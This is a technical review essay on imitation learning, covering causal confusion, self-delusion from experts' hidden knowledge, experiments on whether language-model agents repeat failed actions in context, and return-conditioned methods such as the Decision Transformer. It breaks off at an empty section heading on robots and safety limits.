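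In their tests with 25 demonstrations per task, plain cloning came close to the expert on most of seven standard tasks. It scored 3,258 to the expert's 3,554 on Hopper and 4,605 to 4,487 on HalfCheetah, but only 3,353 to 4,186 on Ant, a four-legged robot. They also repeated earlier experiments in which cloning had done badly, including those of de Haan and colleagues, and got reasonable results with stronger optimisation and different models. They conclude that the standard tasks are too easy to reproduce the failures that engineers meet in real robots. The tasks were also too easy for their simulator method to show an improvement.

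The two accounts largely agree about the mechanism, since de Haan and colleagues also describe causal confusion as an effect of the shift from expert to learner. They disagree about whether more data would fix causal confusion. The inertia results don't show whether many more examples of cars setting off would help, because the extra hours contained mostly ordinary driving. The covariate-shift account better explains why plain cloning often works, while the causal account helps engineers decide which input to hide or vary.

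Spencer and colleagues accept that even unlimited data wouldn't help in one case, when the expert acted on something the learner can't observe.

### When the expert knew more

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) explains this case with a simple game. A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box contains a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The records show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not that the expert knew in advance.

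A model trained on these records correctly learns that experts choose each box half the time and always find a prize. When the model chooses for itself, it picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. The stock trader's clone made the same error when it always predicted a profit.

The error comes from treating the model's own choice as if the expert had made it. Let θ be the location of the prize, a the box opened and o what was inside. If the expert chose the box, the correct way to update the probability of each location is

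p(θ|a,o) ∝ p(θ) × p(a|θ) × p(o|θ,a)

where ∝ means "in proportion to". The factor p(a|θ) is there because the expert's choice is evidence about what the expert knew. If the model chose without knowing θ, its choice is an intervention and this factor drops out:

p(θ|do(a),o) ∝ p(θ) × p(o|θ,a)

Before the box is opened, there is no o to include. The probability that box 1 holds the prize is (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1 if the expert chose it, but still ½ if the model did. If the model then opens box 1 and finds a frog, the formula with do(a) correctly places the prize in box 2. The formula without do(a) gives 0/0, because no expert ever opens a box with a frog in it.

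In a longer game, self-delusion can make a failure *increase* the model's confidence in the action that failed. Ortega and colleagues simulate a row of five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best but is a little erratic, choosing it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model tries machine 3 first and wins nothing:

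| After one loss on machine 3 | Chance that machine 3 is best | Chance of choosing it again |
|---|---|---|
| Before playing | 20% | 20% |
| Treating its choice as the expert's | 33% | 27% |
| Treating its choice as an intervention | 8% | 14% |

The loss is evidence against machine 3, but if an expert had chosen it, that would be stronger evidence in its favour. In one of their simulated runs, a model that treated its own choices as the expert's picked machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times, although machine 1 was the best. Only one of three such runs settled on machine 1, compared with all three runs that used interventions.

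Something similar can happen in text. In an example from Douglas and colleagues, a language model lacks the information to identify who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The name is now part of the text it continues from. In its training data, writers who named an author usually knew who it was, so the model goes on to write as if Maxwell were the author. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the rest of the text makes the hidden facts clear, and larger when it is ambiguous.

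A bigger model or more recordings of the same kind won't remove this error. Ortega and colleagues show that it disappears if the model acts during training while an expert who knows θ says what they would have done at each step. This method resembles DAgger. However, DAgger matters less as the learner gets better at predicting the expert, while a learner without the hidden information needs these corrections however well it predicts.

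Recordings can't supply the same corrections. If the model opens box 2 and the recorded expert opened box 1, the rest of that recording no longer applies. Switching to a recording that starts with box 2 doesn't help, because in that game the prize was in box 2.

### The padlock

The model's own results can also correct the false predictions. Douglas and colleagues tested this with a simulated padlock that opens when its 15 switches match a secret code. A player flips one switch per turn. The first ten digits of the code were the same in every game, and the last five were random. The experts in the training data knew the whole code, so they never needed a second attempt.

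A small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can learn the first ten digits from these games but not the last five. It also learns that the padlock opens once an expert has finished setting the switches. When it played by itself, it therefore predicted that the padlock would open after its own guesses too.

The researchers measured this delusion as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predicted probability that the padlock was open and the true probability. They then trained the model further on its own games, labelling each game a failure if the model hadn't found the code. The divergence fell from 1.39 to 0.18, but the share of padlocks the model opened rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. A model trained only on random play opened 0.05%. The expert games therefore supplied most of the skill, and training on the model's own failures mainly corrected its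 predictions of whether the padlock was open.

### Robot models in 2026

Causal confusion is still a problem in robots built on large pretrained models. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, call it "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem". They list separate fixes for the inertia problem, the copycat problem and others, and note that nobody has shown that a fix for one case works for another. They also cite findings that some robot models base their movements on the camera angle and ignore the instruction.

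In Guo and colleagues' own example, a small network learns to correct a large robot model that stays unchanged. A human operator takes over when the robot goes wrong, and the small network learns the difference between the operator's movement and the large model's planned movement. If the small network receives the planned movement as an input, it can cancel that movement completely, and it then has to learn the operator's whole movement from a few takeovers. Guo and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch, however much data there is. They instead give the small network only the size of the planned movement.

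In a simulated task of sticking a soft pad onto a target, the large model succeeded 57.5% of the time alone and 95% with the corrected design. With the intended movement as an input, success fell to 40%. There were few trials, but the gap between the two designs is large.

They also compared their method with HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger in which the operator takes over and the large model later retrains on the corrections. The robot had to put real plugs into sockets. Each method used two hours of human corrections and was tested on 30 attempts. Success rose from 10% to 20% with HG-DAgger and to 53% with the small network. Expert corrections still help modern robots, but how much they help depends heavily on how the learner uses them.

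### What outcome information can correct

Recorded outcomes do little to help a learner avoid a false cue. Nearly every trip by a good driver ends well, so the brake light and the pedestrian both accompany good returns, and keeping only the successful trips would leave the dataset almost unchanged. Outcomes from the learner's own runs are much more useful, because a car that brakes only when the brake light is on will get worse returns than one that brakes for pedestrians. De Haan and colleagues' search could therefore find the right inputs from total returns alone.

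When the expert had hidden knowledge, outcomes from the learner's own runs can correct its false confidence but may not supply what the expert knew. In the padlock experiment, the model learned that its guesses usually failed, but it did not learn the last five digits. The slot machine problem is easier because each result provides some evidence about which machine is best. A learner that treats its choices as interventions can find the best machine by continuing to play.

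Expert relabelling has the opposite limitation. DAgger can correct a false cue without outcome information, but it still trains the learner to do what the expert would do. If the demonstrators who made the hundred decisions labelled the situation again, they would presumably choose in the same proportions, and the learner would do no better, but the recorded returns are enough to identify safe as the better choice.

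## Do language models repeat actions they have just seen fail?

When a training example gives the action before the outcome, the outcome can't affect the model's prediction of that action. But when an agent makes several attempts at a task, its prompt contains the first action and its result by the time it chooses the second. A next-token predictor can use everything in its prompt, so the first result can affect the second action. Changing behaviour this way, without changing the model's parameters, is called in-context learning.

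The cloning loss doesn't determine how a model will use the earlier result. People who get an error message usually change something, and a model that copies them would do the same. But text also repeats itself, so training favours copying earlier phrases. If a prompt lists the hundred decisions with their returns and asks for one more, a model will usually pick habit if it continues the pattern, but it will pick safe if it compares the returns.

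### The most frequent action

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on Google's Gemma 2 models using a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average rewards, such as slot machines. The prompt described ten buttons and listed earlier presses with their rewards. To separate the effect of frequency from that of reward, the researchers filled the history with random presses and then repeated the last one up to 100 times. The repeated button was the best one only a tenth of the time.

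The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent button in 96% of cases, and its choice became more certain as the repetitions increased. The 27-billion-parameter model chose that button in 14% of cases. Schmied and colleagues compare this frequency bias to the copycat problem in robots and suggest that it comes from supervised pretraining.

The larger model had a different weakness. It favoured the best button it had already tried and was slow to try others, so after 50 presses it had tested only about 6.5 of the ten on average. It did respond to outcomes, since it preferred buttons that had given high rewards. When the researchers had it try every button at the start, it performed nearly as well as the best standard method.

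That method, called UCB (upper confidence bound), gives each button a score:

score = average reward + C × √(ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of presses, n is the number of times this button has been pressed, and C sets how much to favour buttons with few presses. Schmied and colleagues asked the 27-billion-parameter model to calculate these scores in writing and act on them. It identified the right button 87% of the time, but in those cases it pressed that button only 21% of the time. More often (58%, or 64% according to the paper's introduction), it pressed the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried. Schmied and colleagues call this failure to act on a correct calculation the knowing-doing gap.

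### Changing the rewards but keeping the attempts

A model that improves over several attempts may be learning from its rewards, or it may only be benefiting from having earlier attempts in the prompt. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* by changing only the rewards. In their coding tasks, the model writes a program, and the reward is the share of tests the program passes. The program and its reward then go into the prompt for the next attempt. They also used ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments.

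The researchers compared true rewards with random rewards, no rewards, and flipped rewards that gave the best attempts the lowest scores. The model Qwen-3.5-9B improved by nearly the same amount in every case. Even with flipped rewards, it did much better than it did without seeing any earlier attempts.

Kwon and colleagues gave six models five earlier attempts at each coding problem, for a total of 360 model-problem pairs. In 213 pairs, the earlier attempts brought no improvement. In another 133, they helped, but the model did at least as well with flipped or random rewards as with true ones. In the remaining 14, the attempts helped and the model did best with true rewards. These figures may understate the influence of rewards, because the method counts ties as insensitivity to rewards. For example, a model that solves a problem every time, whatever the rewards, falls among the 133.

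A more direct experiment measured how often Qwen-3.5-9B repeated one of the ten earlier programs in its prompt. The researchers sampled 500 new programs in each condition.

| Contents of the prompt | Rewrites the worst program | Rewrites the best program |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier programs | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Programs without rewards | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Programs with true rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| As above, but with this program's reward flipped | 3.0% | 1.6% |
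| True rewards, with this program listed last | 3.2% | 13.2% |

Showing the worst program made the model over four times as likely to write it again. Adding its low reward reduced the rate slightly, but the model still repeated the program over three times as often as when the prompt left it out. From changes in the worst program's log-probability, Kwon and colleagues estimate that the reward's effect is about 14% as large as the effect of showing the program. The rewards did more to promote the best program than to suppress the worst. Adding the true rewards raised the best program's rewrite rate by 1.2 percentage points, while showing it without rewards had added only 0.7.

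Neither labelling every program a failure nor telling the model to try something different reduced repetition much. Replacing the programs with a written summary of what had gone wrong reduced it much more, and the rate at which the model wrote the worst program again fell to 0.5%.

### Separating the failed call from the error message

Error messages are more informative than a score because they can explain what went wrong. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested whether error messages stop small language agents from repeating a mistake. The six models, which had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, worked in a simulated office with tools for handling files, contacts and calendars.

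Each test started partway through a task. Gumaan introduced a typical mistake into the correct next call, such as a missing argument or a slightly wrong tool name. The altered call could not work, so repeating it was always wrong. He then compared the model's probability of making that call before and after adding the call and its error message to the transcript.

After the failure, the average probability of the failed call among four candidates rose from 0.06 to 0.54. When the models always chose the most likely next token, they repeated the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, up from none before the failure. The smallest model did so in 43% of cases, while Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B never did.

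The models might have misunderstood the error message, or the presence of the call in the transcript might have led them to copy it. To tell these apart, Gumaan kept the call the same and changed the reply. Besides the real error message, he used a neutral reply, "Call recorded.", and a false report of success. These are counterfactual observations, meaning replies the tool could have given but didn't. The total change in the call's log-probability then splits into two parts:

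copying effect = log p(call | call and neutral reply in transcript) − log p(call | neither in transcript)

meaning effect = log p(call | call and error in transcript) − log p(call | call and neutral reply in transcript)

On the office tasks, the copying effect averaged 14.5 and the total change was 17.4, so copying accounted for 83%. The remaining 17% came from the error message, which made the failed call slightly more likely, perhaps because it mentioned the tool and the argument again. In a second set of tests, on repairing Python programs, the interpreter's error messages made repetition slightly less likely, but copying had a far stronger effect. For one model, the effect of copying was +71.0 and that of the error messages was −0.7.

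The neutral reply is an imperfect baseline because an agent has little reason to repeat a call that the system has already recorded. A model that correctly interpreted both replies would avoid the call after either one, so its meaning effect would be close to zero. But it would not show the large copying effect that Gumaan found. The call under test was also much less likely when the transcript contained a different failed call than when it contained the tested call itself, so the effect was not a general rise in the probability of every plausible call.

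More detailed error messages made no clear difference to repetition. Quoting the failed call again inside the message made repetition more likely, and so did a second failure of the same call. Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the total effect.

Gumaan then let a 500-million-parameter model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work through 24 tasks with different ways of handling failures:

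| Handling of a failed call | Share of failed actions that repeated an earlier failure | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and the error message | 31% | 42% |
| Keep both and add an instruction not to repeat | 24% | 58% |
| Replace the call with a description | 16% | 33% |
| Delete the failed step | 80% | 33% |
| Keep both and block exact repeats | 8% | 42% |

Deleting the failed step made repetition much worse. The model always chose its most likely action, so it made the same call when it saw the same prompt again. Some randomness in its choices would have weakened this effect. Blocking repeats worked, but the model solved no more tasks, partly because it often wrote prose instead of calling a tool. With the instruction, the model solved more tasks but did not clearly repeat itself less. With only 24 tasks, the reason it solved more is uncertain.

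### Evidence that models learn from rewards

Other experiments show large improvements from rewards in the prompt. In *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.1 plays the Game of 24, which requires combining four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Each new prompt includes the earlier attempts and their rewards, which GPT-4.1 itself assigns by rating how promising each step looks. The instructions alternate between trying something new and giving the best answer based on those attempts.

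The model solved 90% of the problems within 50 attempts. Independent attempts solved 49%, even though the researchers used the true answers to pick out the successes. Performance fell when they set every reward to zero.

The strongest evidence comes from a task whose answers the model could not have known. Song and colleagues asked it to write the abstracts of papers published after its training data ended, and rewarded it for overlap with the real abstracts. Its scores kept rising over 200 attempts, while the scores of independent attempts soon levelled off. The researchers also examined the attention heads of Qwen3-32B, the components that determine which earlier text influences each prediction. In 29% of the heads, attention to an earlier response correlated with that response's reward, compared with the 5% expected by chance. The network therefore processes high- and low-reward responses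 differently, although the correlation doesn't show how strongly this affects its answers.

Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, found that learning can depend on removing the failures. Their models sorted bank customers' questions into 77 categories without a list of the categories. After each answer, the prompt stated whether it was right or wrong. Llama 3.1 8B gave these results on new questions:

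| Earlier answers in the prompt | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Right and wrong, with true feedback | 16% | 18% |
| Right answers only | 15% | 65% |
| Wrong answers only | 15% | 6% |
| Right and wrong, with reversed feedback | 15% | 10% |
| Right and wrong, without feedback | 16% | 3% |

The model learned almost nothing when its prompt contained both right and wrong answers, even though it was told which were wrong. When a separate program removed the wrong answers, accuracy rose above 60%. The program selected answers by outcome, so the model only had to imitate those that remained. The model still had to find the right answers itself, since nobody supplied examples.

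A modified method put a random tenth of the model's earlier answers into each prompt. When both right and wrong answers were included, accuracy rose from 17% to 46%, so the model could learn something despite its mistakes. When only right answers were included, accuracy reached 66%.

### Do these findings conflict?

Some of the apparent conflict comes from different baselines. In the rewriting experiment by Kwon and colleagues, labelling the program with a low reward appears to help compared with showing it unlabelled, but not compared with leaving it out of the prompt. A model can therefore respond correctly to a reward and still become more likely to repeat a failed action.

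The tasks also differ in how much information the reward adds. In the banking test, feedback is the main evidence about which of 77 categories is right, and "wrong" rules out only one of them. In the coding tests, a model can judge a program partly by reading the code, and even a failed program may contain useful lines. This difference could explain why learning collapsed without feedback in the banking test but hardly changed in the coding tests. It could also explain why rewards helped so much with the unseen abstracts.

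The results on ScienceWorld are harder to reconcile. Song and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 mini did worse when every reward was zero, while Kwon and colleagues found that Qwen-3.5-9B improved by about the same amount with true, flipped, random or missing rewards. The manipulations differ, because zeros mark every attempt as a failure and missing rewards don't. Song and colleagues also report the best result up to each attempt in this comparison, while Kwon and colleagues report the average result at each attempt.

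Different instructions are a less likely explanation, because Kwon and colleagues got similar results when they told the model to explore, use its best attempts or reason about the rewards. GPT-4.1 mini may make better use of rewards than Qwen-3.5-9B. Running both sets of manipulations on both models would test this.

### Larger models and models that reason

Size reduces some forms of repetition. Frequency bias had nearly disappeared in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, and Gumaan found weaker effects in the larger models within each family. In his tests, the larger models copied less but did not make better use of the error message. A line fitted to the effect in his six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model can move that point to anywhere between 20 and 79 billion. Gumaan advises against relying on this estimate.

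In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found a related problem in models that kept a running total by looking up a number at each turn and adding it. The researchers replaced some of the earlier totals with wrong ones and counted a later turn as correct if the model added properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Models made more new mistakes when their history contained more errors, and this was true of larger models too. "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, were not affected by the earlier mistakes.

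Nothing in that history marked the totals as wrong, so the experiment measures how models copy a pattern of poor work, not how they respond to failure. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, also without a failure signal. They placed a wrong answer in the conversation, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier reply, and left it uncorrected. For GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, performance fell by 38% on mathematics and 40% on coding. Frontier models released in 2026 can therefore still copy mistakes when nobody points them out, although stronger models have come out since.

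In *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026), models kept to their earlier reasoning roughly as strongly when it was bad as when it was good, which may explain why quality matters so little.

Recognising the mistake helps some models but not others. *Contextual Drag* (2026) gave models a wrong draft and then examined only the cases where they had explicitly judged it incorrect. Nvidia's Nemotron models partly recovered, and sometimes did better than they had without a draft. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons before it answers, still did much worse than it had without one, which is another example of the knowing-doing gap.

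Reasoning also leaves many failures uncorrected. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that thinking models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary models on tasks that reward step-by-step work. But on one of these tasks, a set of visual puzzles, the thinking models' recovery rate was only 23%. On LogiQA2, a test of logical reading, the ordinary models recovered more often and had a higher overall score (58.4% versus 54.1%).

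The experiments that best isolate the effect of the outcome, by changing the reward or error message while keeping the action fixed, used smaller models. Gumaan's largest model had 1.7 billion parameters, and Kwon and colleagues tested no models above 100 billion. Their results can't show how strongly an explicit failure message affects the largest models.

### Training models to respond to failure

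Reinforcement learning should help, because it rewards a model for making better choices after a failure. Schmied and colleagues trained Gemma models on bandit problems, rewarding both the written reasoning and the button it led to. Training reduced how often the models chose the most frequent button from 70% to 35% when the history repeated a button at most ten times, but the rate stayed high after many repetitions. An extra reward for pressing untried buttons raised the share of buttons tested from 50% to 70%.

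The training examples also need to contain mistakes. Nam and colleagues found that small models still copied errors in a conversation after ordinary reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Adding artificial errors to the training conversations improved the models' performance in conversations containing errors by 43–60% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning.

Another method reduces copying without using rewards from the task. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that agents imitate their own earlier responses more strongly when the prompt contains a longer history. For the same situation, they generated one response with a long history and one with a short history, then trained the model to prefer the short-history response. This reduced imitation and improved performance across eight agent environments.

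Training can also make a model give up on an action too soon. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on bandit problems, using reinforcement learning and imitation of UCB. The trained models matched standard bandit methods on average and continued to do well in games six times as long. But they were more likely than the untrained models to abandon the best option early and never return to it. Some of the models rewarded for matching UCB beat it on average by dropping options after a few poor results. If an option with a high average reward starts with a loss, such a model may drop it and never try it again.

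## What changes when the outcome is stated before the action?

An agent that retries a task has the results of its earlier attempts in its prompt, but it often repeats those attempts. Outcome conditioning instead gives the model the result of the action it has to predict. In training, that result comes from the recording, and when the model is used, an operator specifies the result they want.

### Reweighting the demonstrators' habits

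Call the outcome z. Bayes' rule, which gave the best prediction for text that reports the outcome first, also gives the policy of an outcome-conditioned model. It comes from writing the probability of action a followed by outcome z in two ways:

β(a|s) × p(z|s,a) = p(z|s) × p(a|s,z)

Dividing both sides by p(z|s) gives

p(a|s,z) = β(a|s) × p(z|s,a) / p(z|s)

The probability of an action given the requested outcome is how often demonstrators chose the action, multiplied by how often the outcome followed it, divided by how often the outcome occurred overall. An action therefore becomes more probable than it was in the data only if it made the requested outcome more likely than usual.

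*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) derives this formula as the policy that a conditioned model with enough capacity learns from unlimited data. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same formula for continuous returns, with probability densities in place of probabilities.

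In the hundred decisions, 20% of all choices returned 1 and 70% returned 0. The multiplier in the table below is p(z|s,a) / p(z|s).

| Action | Share of the data | Multiplier for a return of 1 | New probability | Multiplier for a return of 0 | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 1 / 0.7 | 1 |
| Safe | 0.2 | 1 / 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gamble | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the operator requests a return of 1, the model always chooses safe and earns 1, compared with the clone's average of 0.1. If the operator requests 0, the same model always chooses habit. (A request for 2 produces the gamble, because only lucky gambles ever returned 2.)

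The demonstrators' habits matter more when several actions can lead to the same outcome. Suppose ten of the seventy habit decisions had returned 1, along with the twenty safe ones. A request for 1 would then produce safe two-thirds of the time and habit one-third. Habit would get that share even though it succeeds only one time in seven, because the demonstrators chose it so often.

*Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019) uses the same comparison to measure how much an action contributed to a return. The measure is 1 minus the ratio of the action's usual probability to its probability given the return. In this altered example, it is 1 − 0.2/0.667 = 0.7 for safe and 1 − 0.7/0.333 = −1.1 for habit. It is zero for an action that is equally common among the successes and in the data as a whole.

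Failures remain useful as training data because they show which actions lead to low returns. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (Kumar, Peng and Levine, 2019) describes a mediocre run as optimal supervision for a mediocre target. With exact counts, the seventy habit decisions do not affect the answer for a return of 1. They can help when a neural network uses the same parameters for every request, since it may learn how actions and results vary together. *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent that has hit a ball a few times and measured the ball's speed. The agent should be able to infer that a higher speed requires a harder hit, even if it has never hit the ball hard enough to reach that speed.

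### Labels from hindsight

Outcome conditioning labels each action with what happened later in the recording, so nobody has to judge the actions. This is called hindsight labelling. The label describes the actual outcome, even if the actor intended a different one. If a robot tries to push a cup to the edge of a table but leaves it in the middle, the recording is still a successful demonstration of pushing a cup to the middle.

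In *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trace the idea of relabeling a run with the states it reached to work by Kaelbling in 1993. A 2017 method, hindsight experience replay, made the idea popular but used the new labels to estimate the value of actions, while Ghosh and colleagues used them for plain imitation. Their agent tries to reach a goal, relabels the run with the states it actually reached, clones its own actions under those labels, and tries again. Any later state in a run can serve as the goal for an earlier action, so a run of 50 steps yields 1,225 examples.

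The same relabelling can extend a small set of expert demonstrations. A driver who passes the station on the way to the office also demonstrates how to reach the station. Ding, Phielipp and colleagues (2019) point out in *Goal-conditioned Imitation Learning* that the method assumes the expert took roughly the fastest route between any two points on the way.

*Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) applied hindsight labels to rewards. Many reinforcement learning methods predict the reward from an action, whereas this method takes a desired reward and a time limit as input and outputs an action. A single run of 1,000 steps gives roughly half a million examples, because every pair of earlier and later moments shows how to earn some reward in some amount of time. Schmidhuber also proposed requesting *more than* a given reward, using training runs labeled with, for example, half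 of what they had earned.

Srivastava and colleagues turned this proposal into a working algorithm. They quote Barto and Dietterich's earlier judgement on whether reinforcement learning could become supervised learning: "In general, there is no way to do this." Their agent starts with random actions and stores its best runs. It then requests returns between the average of the top runs and one standard deviation above it, adds the new runs to its store, and retrains. Each round changes the model and improves the behaviour policy β. Because the agent stores only its best runs, it may not follow requests for low returns after training.

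Kumar and colleagues independently developed a similar method. They reported that some versions performed well, but still significantly worse than the best reinforcement learning methods of the time.

### How the Decision Transformer works

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applies return conditioning to fixed datasets, using the same type of network as GPT language models. It represents each step of a run as three tokens: the return-to-go (the return from that step onwards), the situation and the action.

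Lambert's thermostat run, with rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1, would become this sequence:

2, 65°F, on, 2, 67°F, on, 2, 69°F, on, 1, 71°F, off

The sequence contains returns-to-go instead of the individual rewards because the action should depend on what is still to come. Training then works as follows:

1. Add up the recorded rewards to get the return-to-go at every step.
2. Take a stretch of K steps from a recording, which makes 3K tokens. Chen and colleagues used 30 steps for most of their Atari games.
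3. Convert each token into a list of numbers, with a separate conversion for returns, situations and actions, and add information about the time step.
4. At each situation token, have the network predict the action from that token and the ones before it.
5. Compare the prediction with the recorded action and adjust the network.

For a choice between separate actions, the loss is the cloning loss with the returns-to-go added to the input:

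loss = − average of log π(aₜ | returns-to-go and situations up to step t, actions before step t)

For continuous actions, such as the force at a robot's joint, the loss is the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions. The standard version doesn't train the network to predict returns or situations, because Chen and colleagues found that doing so didn't improve performance.

At use, there are no future rewards to add up, so the operator supplies the first return-to-go:

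1. Set a target return and give the network the starting situation.
2. Carry out the action the network predicts.
3. Observe the reward and the new situation.
4. Subtract the reward from the target, add the new target and situation to the sequence, and return to step 2.

If the thermostat starts with a target of 2, the target stays at 2 through the unrewarded readings of 65°F and 67°F, then drops to 1 after the reward at 69°F. If the reward weren't subtracted, the network would still receive a target of 2 at the last step, where no recording could have earned more than 1. Subtracting a negative reward raises the target, so Srivastava and colleagues capped it at an estimate of the highest achievable return, although only a simulated moon landing needed the cap.

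The Key-to-Door task shows how much conditioning on the return can help. An agent earns a reward for reaching a door, but only if it picked up a key two rooms earlier. Random actions succeed 3.1% of the time. Chen and colleagues trained a Decision Transformer and a plain behavior clone on the same 10,000 runs of random actions. The Decision Transformer succeeded in 94.6% of its attempts, and the clone in 1.6%.

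Chen and colleagues also varied the target return. The achieved returns were highly correlated with the requested ones on every task, and matched them almost perfectly on the game Pong and two simulated robots. On the game Seaquest, requesting a return higher than any in the dataset sometimes produced one.

### Other kinds of condition

The formula works for any outcome that one can compute from a recording. *Generalized Decision Transformer for Offline Hindsight Information Matching* (2021) groups the different choices under one framework, in which the model learns to match some piece of information about the future. The main choices are:

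| Condition | Label from the recording | Example of a request |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Rewards still to come | Earn 20 |
| Average return | Rewards still to come, divided by the steps left | Earn 0.5 per step |
| Goal | A state that the run reached later | Put the block on the shelf |
| Return and cost | Rewards and costs still to come | Earn 20 at a cost of 5 |
| Advantage | Estimated difference from the average action | Do better than usual here |
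| Written verdict | The advantage reduced to a phrase | "Advantage: positive" |

A goal is more specific than a return, because a robot might get the same reward for placing a block in many different positions. *Goal-Conditioned Decision Transformer for Multi-Goal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Gajewski, Żurek and colleagues, 2024) gives the network both the desired and the current position of the object. On simulated pushing and lifting tasks, the robot arm still succeeded over 80% of the time when three-quarters of its training data came from random actions and only a quarter from an expert. Performance dropped sharply when the expert share was smaller.

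The advantage separates the quality of an action from the quality of the situation. A chess player who is a queen ahead will probably win after almost any reasonable move, so the win is weak evidence that a particular move was good. Kumar and colleagues calculate the advantage by subtracting the expected return in the situation from the return that followed. They found that conditioning on the advantage was more effective than conditioning on the return itself.

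In the hundred decisions, only the safe action has a positive average advantage, so a request for "positive" would always produce it. This requires an accurate estimate of each action's average, because labels based on single returns would also mark the five lucky gambles as positive.

### Which design choices matter

Emmons and colleagues tested which parts of these methods are necessary by replacing the transformer with a plain two-layer network that received only the current situation and the desired outcome. On simulated walking robots, it averaged 54.7 out of 100, close to the Decision Transformer's 57.0, so outcome conditioning does not require a transformer. A transformer may still help on other tasks. When Chen and colleagues limited their network to a single step of history, its score on the Atari game Breakout fell from 267.5 to 73.9. They suggest that a longer history helps the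 network identify which policy in the data it is continuing.

The choice of condition made a much larger difference in the experiments of Emmons and colleagues. They compared goals with average returns on two sets of robot tasks, again with scores out of 100:

| Tasks | Conditioned on a goal | Conditioned on average return |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 53.5 | 25.6 |
| Robot arm in a kitchen | 54.0 | 1.0 |

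The spatial information in a goal may help the network generalise. Goal conditioning also has an advantage in this comparison because it relies on an operator who knows which state earns the reward, such as the maze's exit, while return conditioning needs only the recorded rewards.

A conditioned network has to represent the poor policies in the data as well as the good ones, and larger networks than are usual for cloning often did better. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to prevent it from memorising examples, usually helped on a small set of human kitchen demonstrations but made a one-legged hopping robot perform worse.

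Prediction error on held-out recordings was unreliable for choosing these settings, as it was for detecting causal confusion. In the kitchen tasks, returns differed by a factor of up to 1.4 between networks with nearly identical errors.

The operator also has to find a good target return. One dataset for a two-legged robot combined runs from a medium-quality policy and an expert. A target of 100 produced a return of about 70, while a target of 110 produced about 105. The network imitated one group or the other and could not produce anything in between. Emmons and colleagues chose their targets by testing them on each task, which an operator with only the fixed dataset can't do.

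### How a conditioned model differs from a planner

A planner would compare the average returns of the three actions and choose safe. A conditioned model instead reproduces whichever actions accompanied the requested outcome, without comparing averages. The preference for a high return comes from the operator, since a request for −4 produces the gamble as reliably as a request for 1 produces safe.

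Conditioning makes the policy respond to changes in what actions lead to. If we again swap the returns of habit and safe and retrain, the conditioned model chooses habit when we request 1, while the plain clone doesn't change. By Kenton and colleagues' test, the conditioned model with a fixed request for 1 therefore behaves more like an agent than the clone does.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that a conditioned policy can match the best possible policy if actions have predictable results, the target equals the best achievable return, and the data include runs that achieve that return from every starting situation. A planner can compute the best return itself. The Trajectory Transformer, a related 2021 model, also predicts future situations and rewards and searches through possible continuations, so Brandfonbrener and colleagues classify it separately.

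A planner can also combine parts of different recordings. Suppose one traveller walks to the station and takes a slow train, while another arrives by bus and takes a fast one. A planner could combine the walk with the fast train. A return-conditioned model labels the walk with the slow journey that followed it. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that such models cannot make these combinations in general, even with unlimited data.

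*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) addresses this by changing the labels. Working backward from the end of each run, it replaces the recorded return-to-go with the best return the data supports after the same action. The walk to the station would then be labeled with the fast journey's return. Relabeling does some of a planner's work, and the model still learns by imitation.

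### Robots and safety limits in 2025 and 2026

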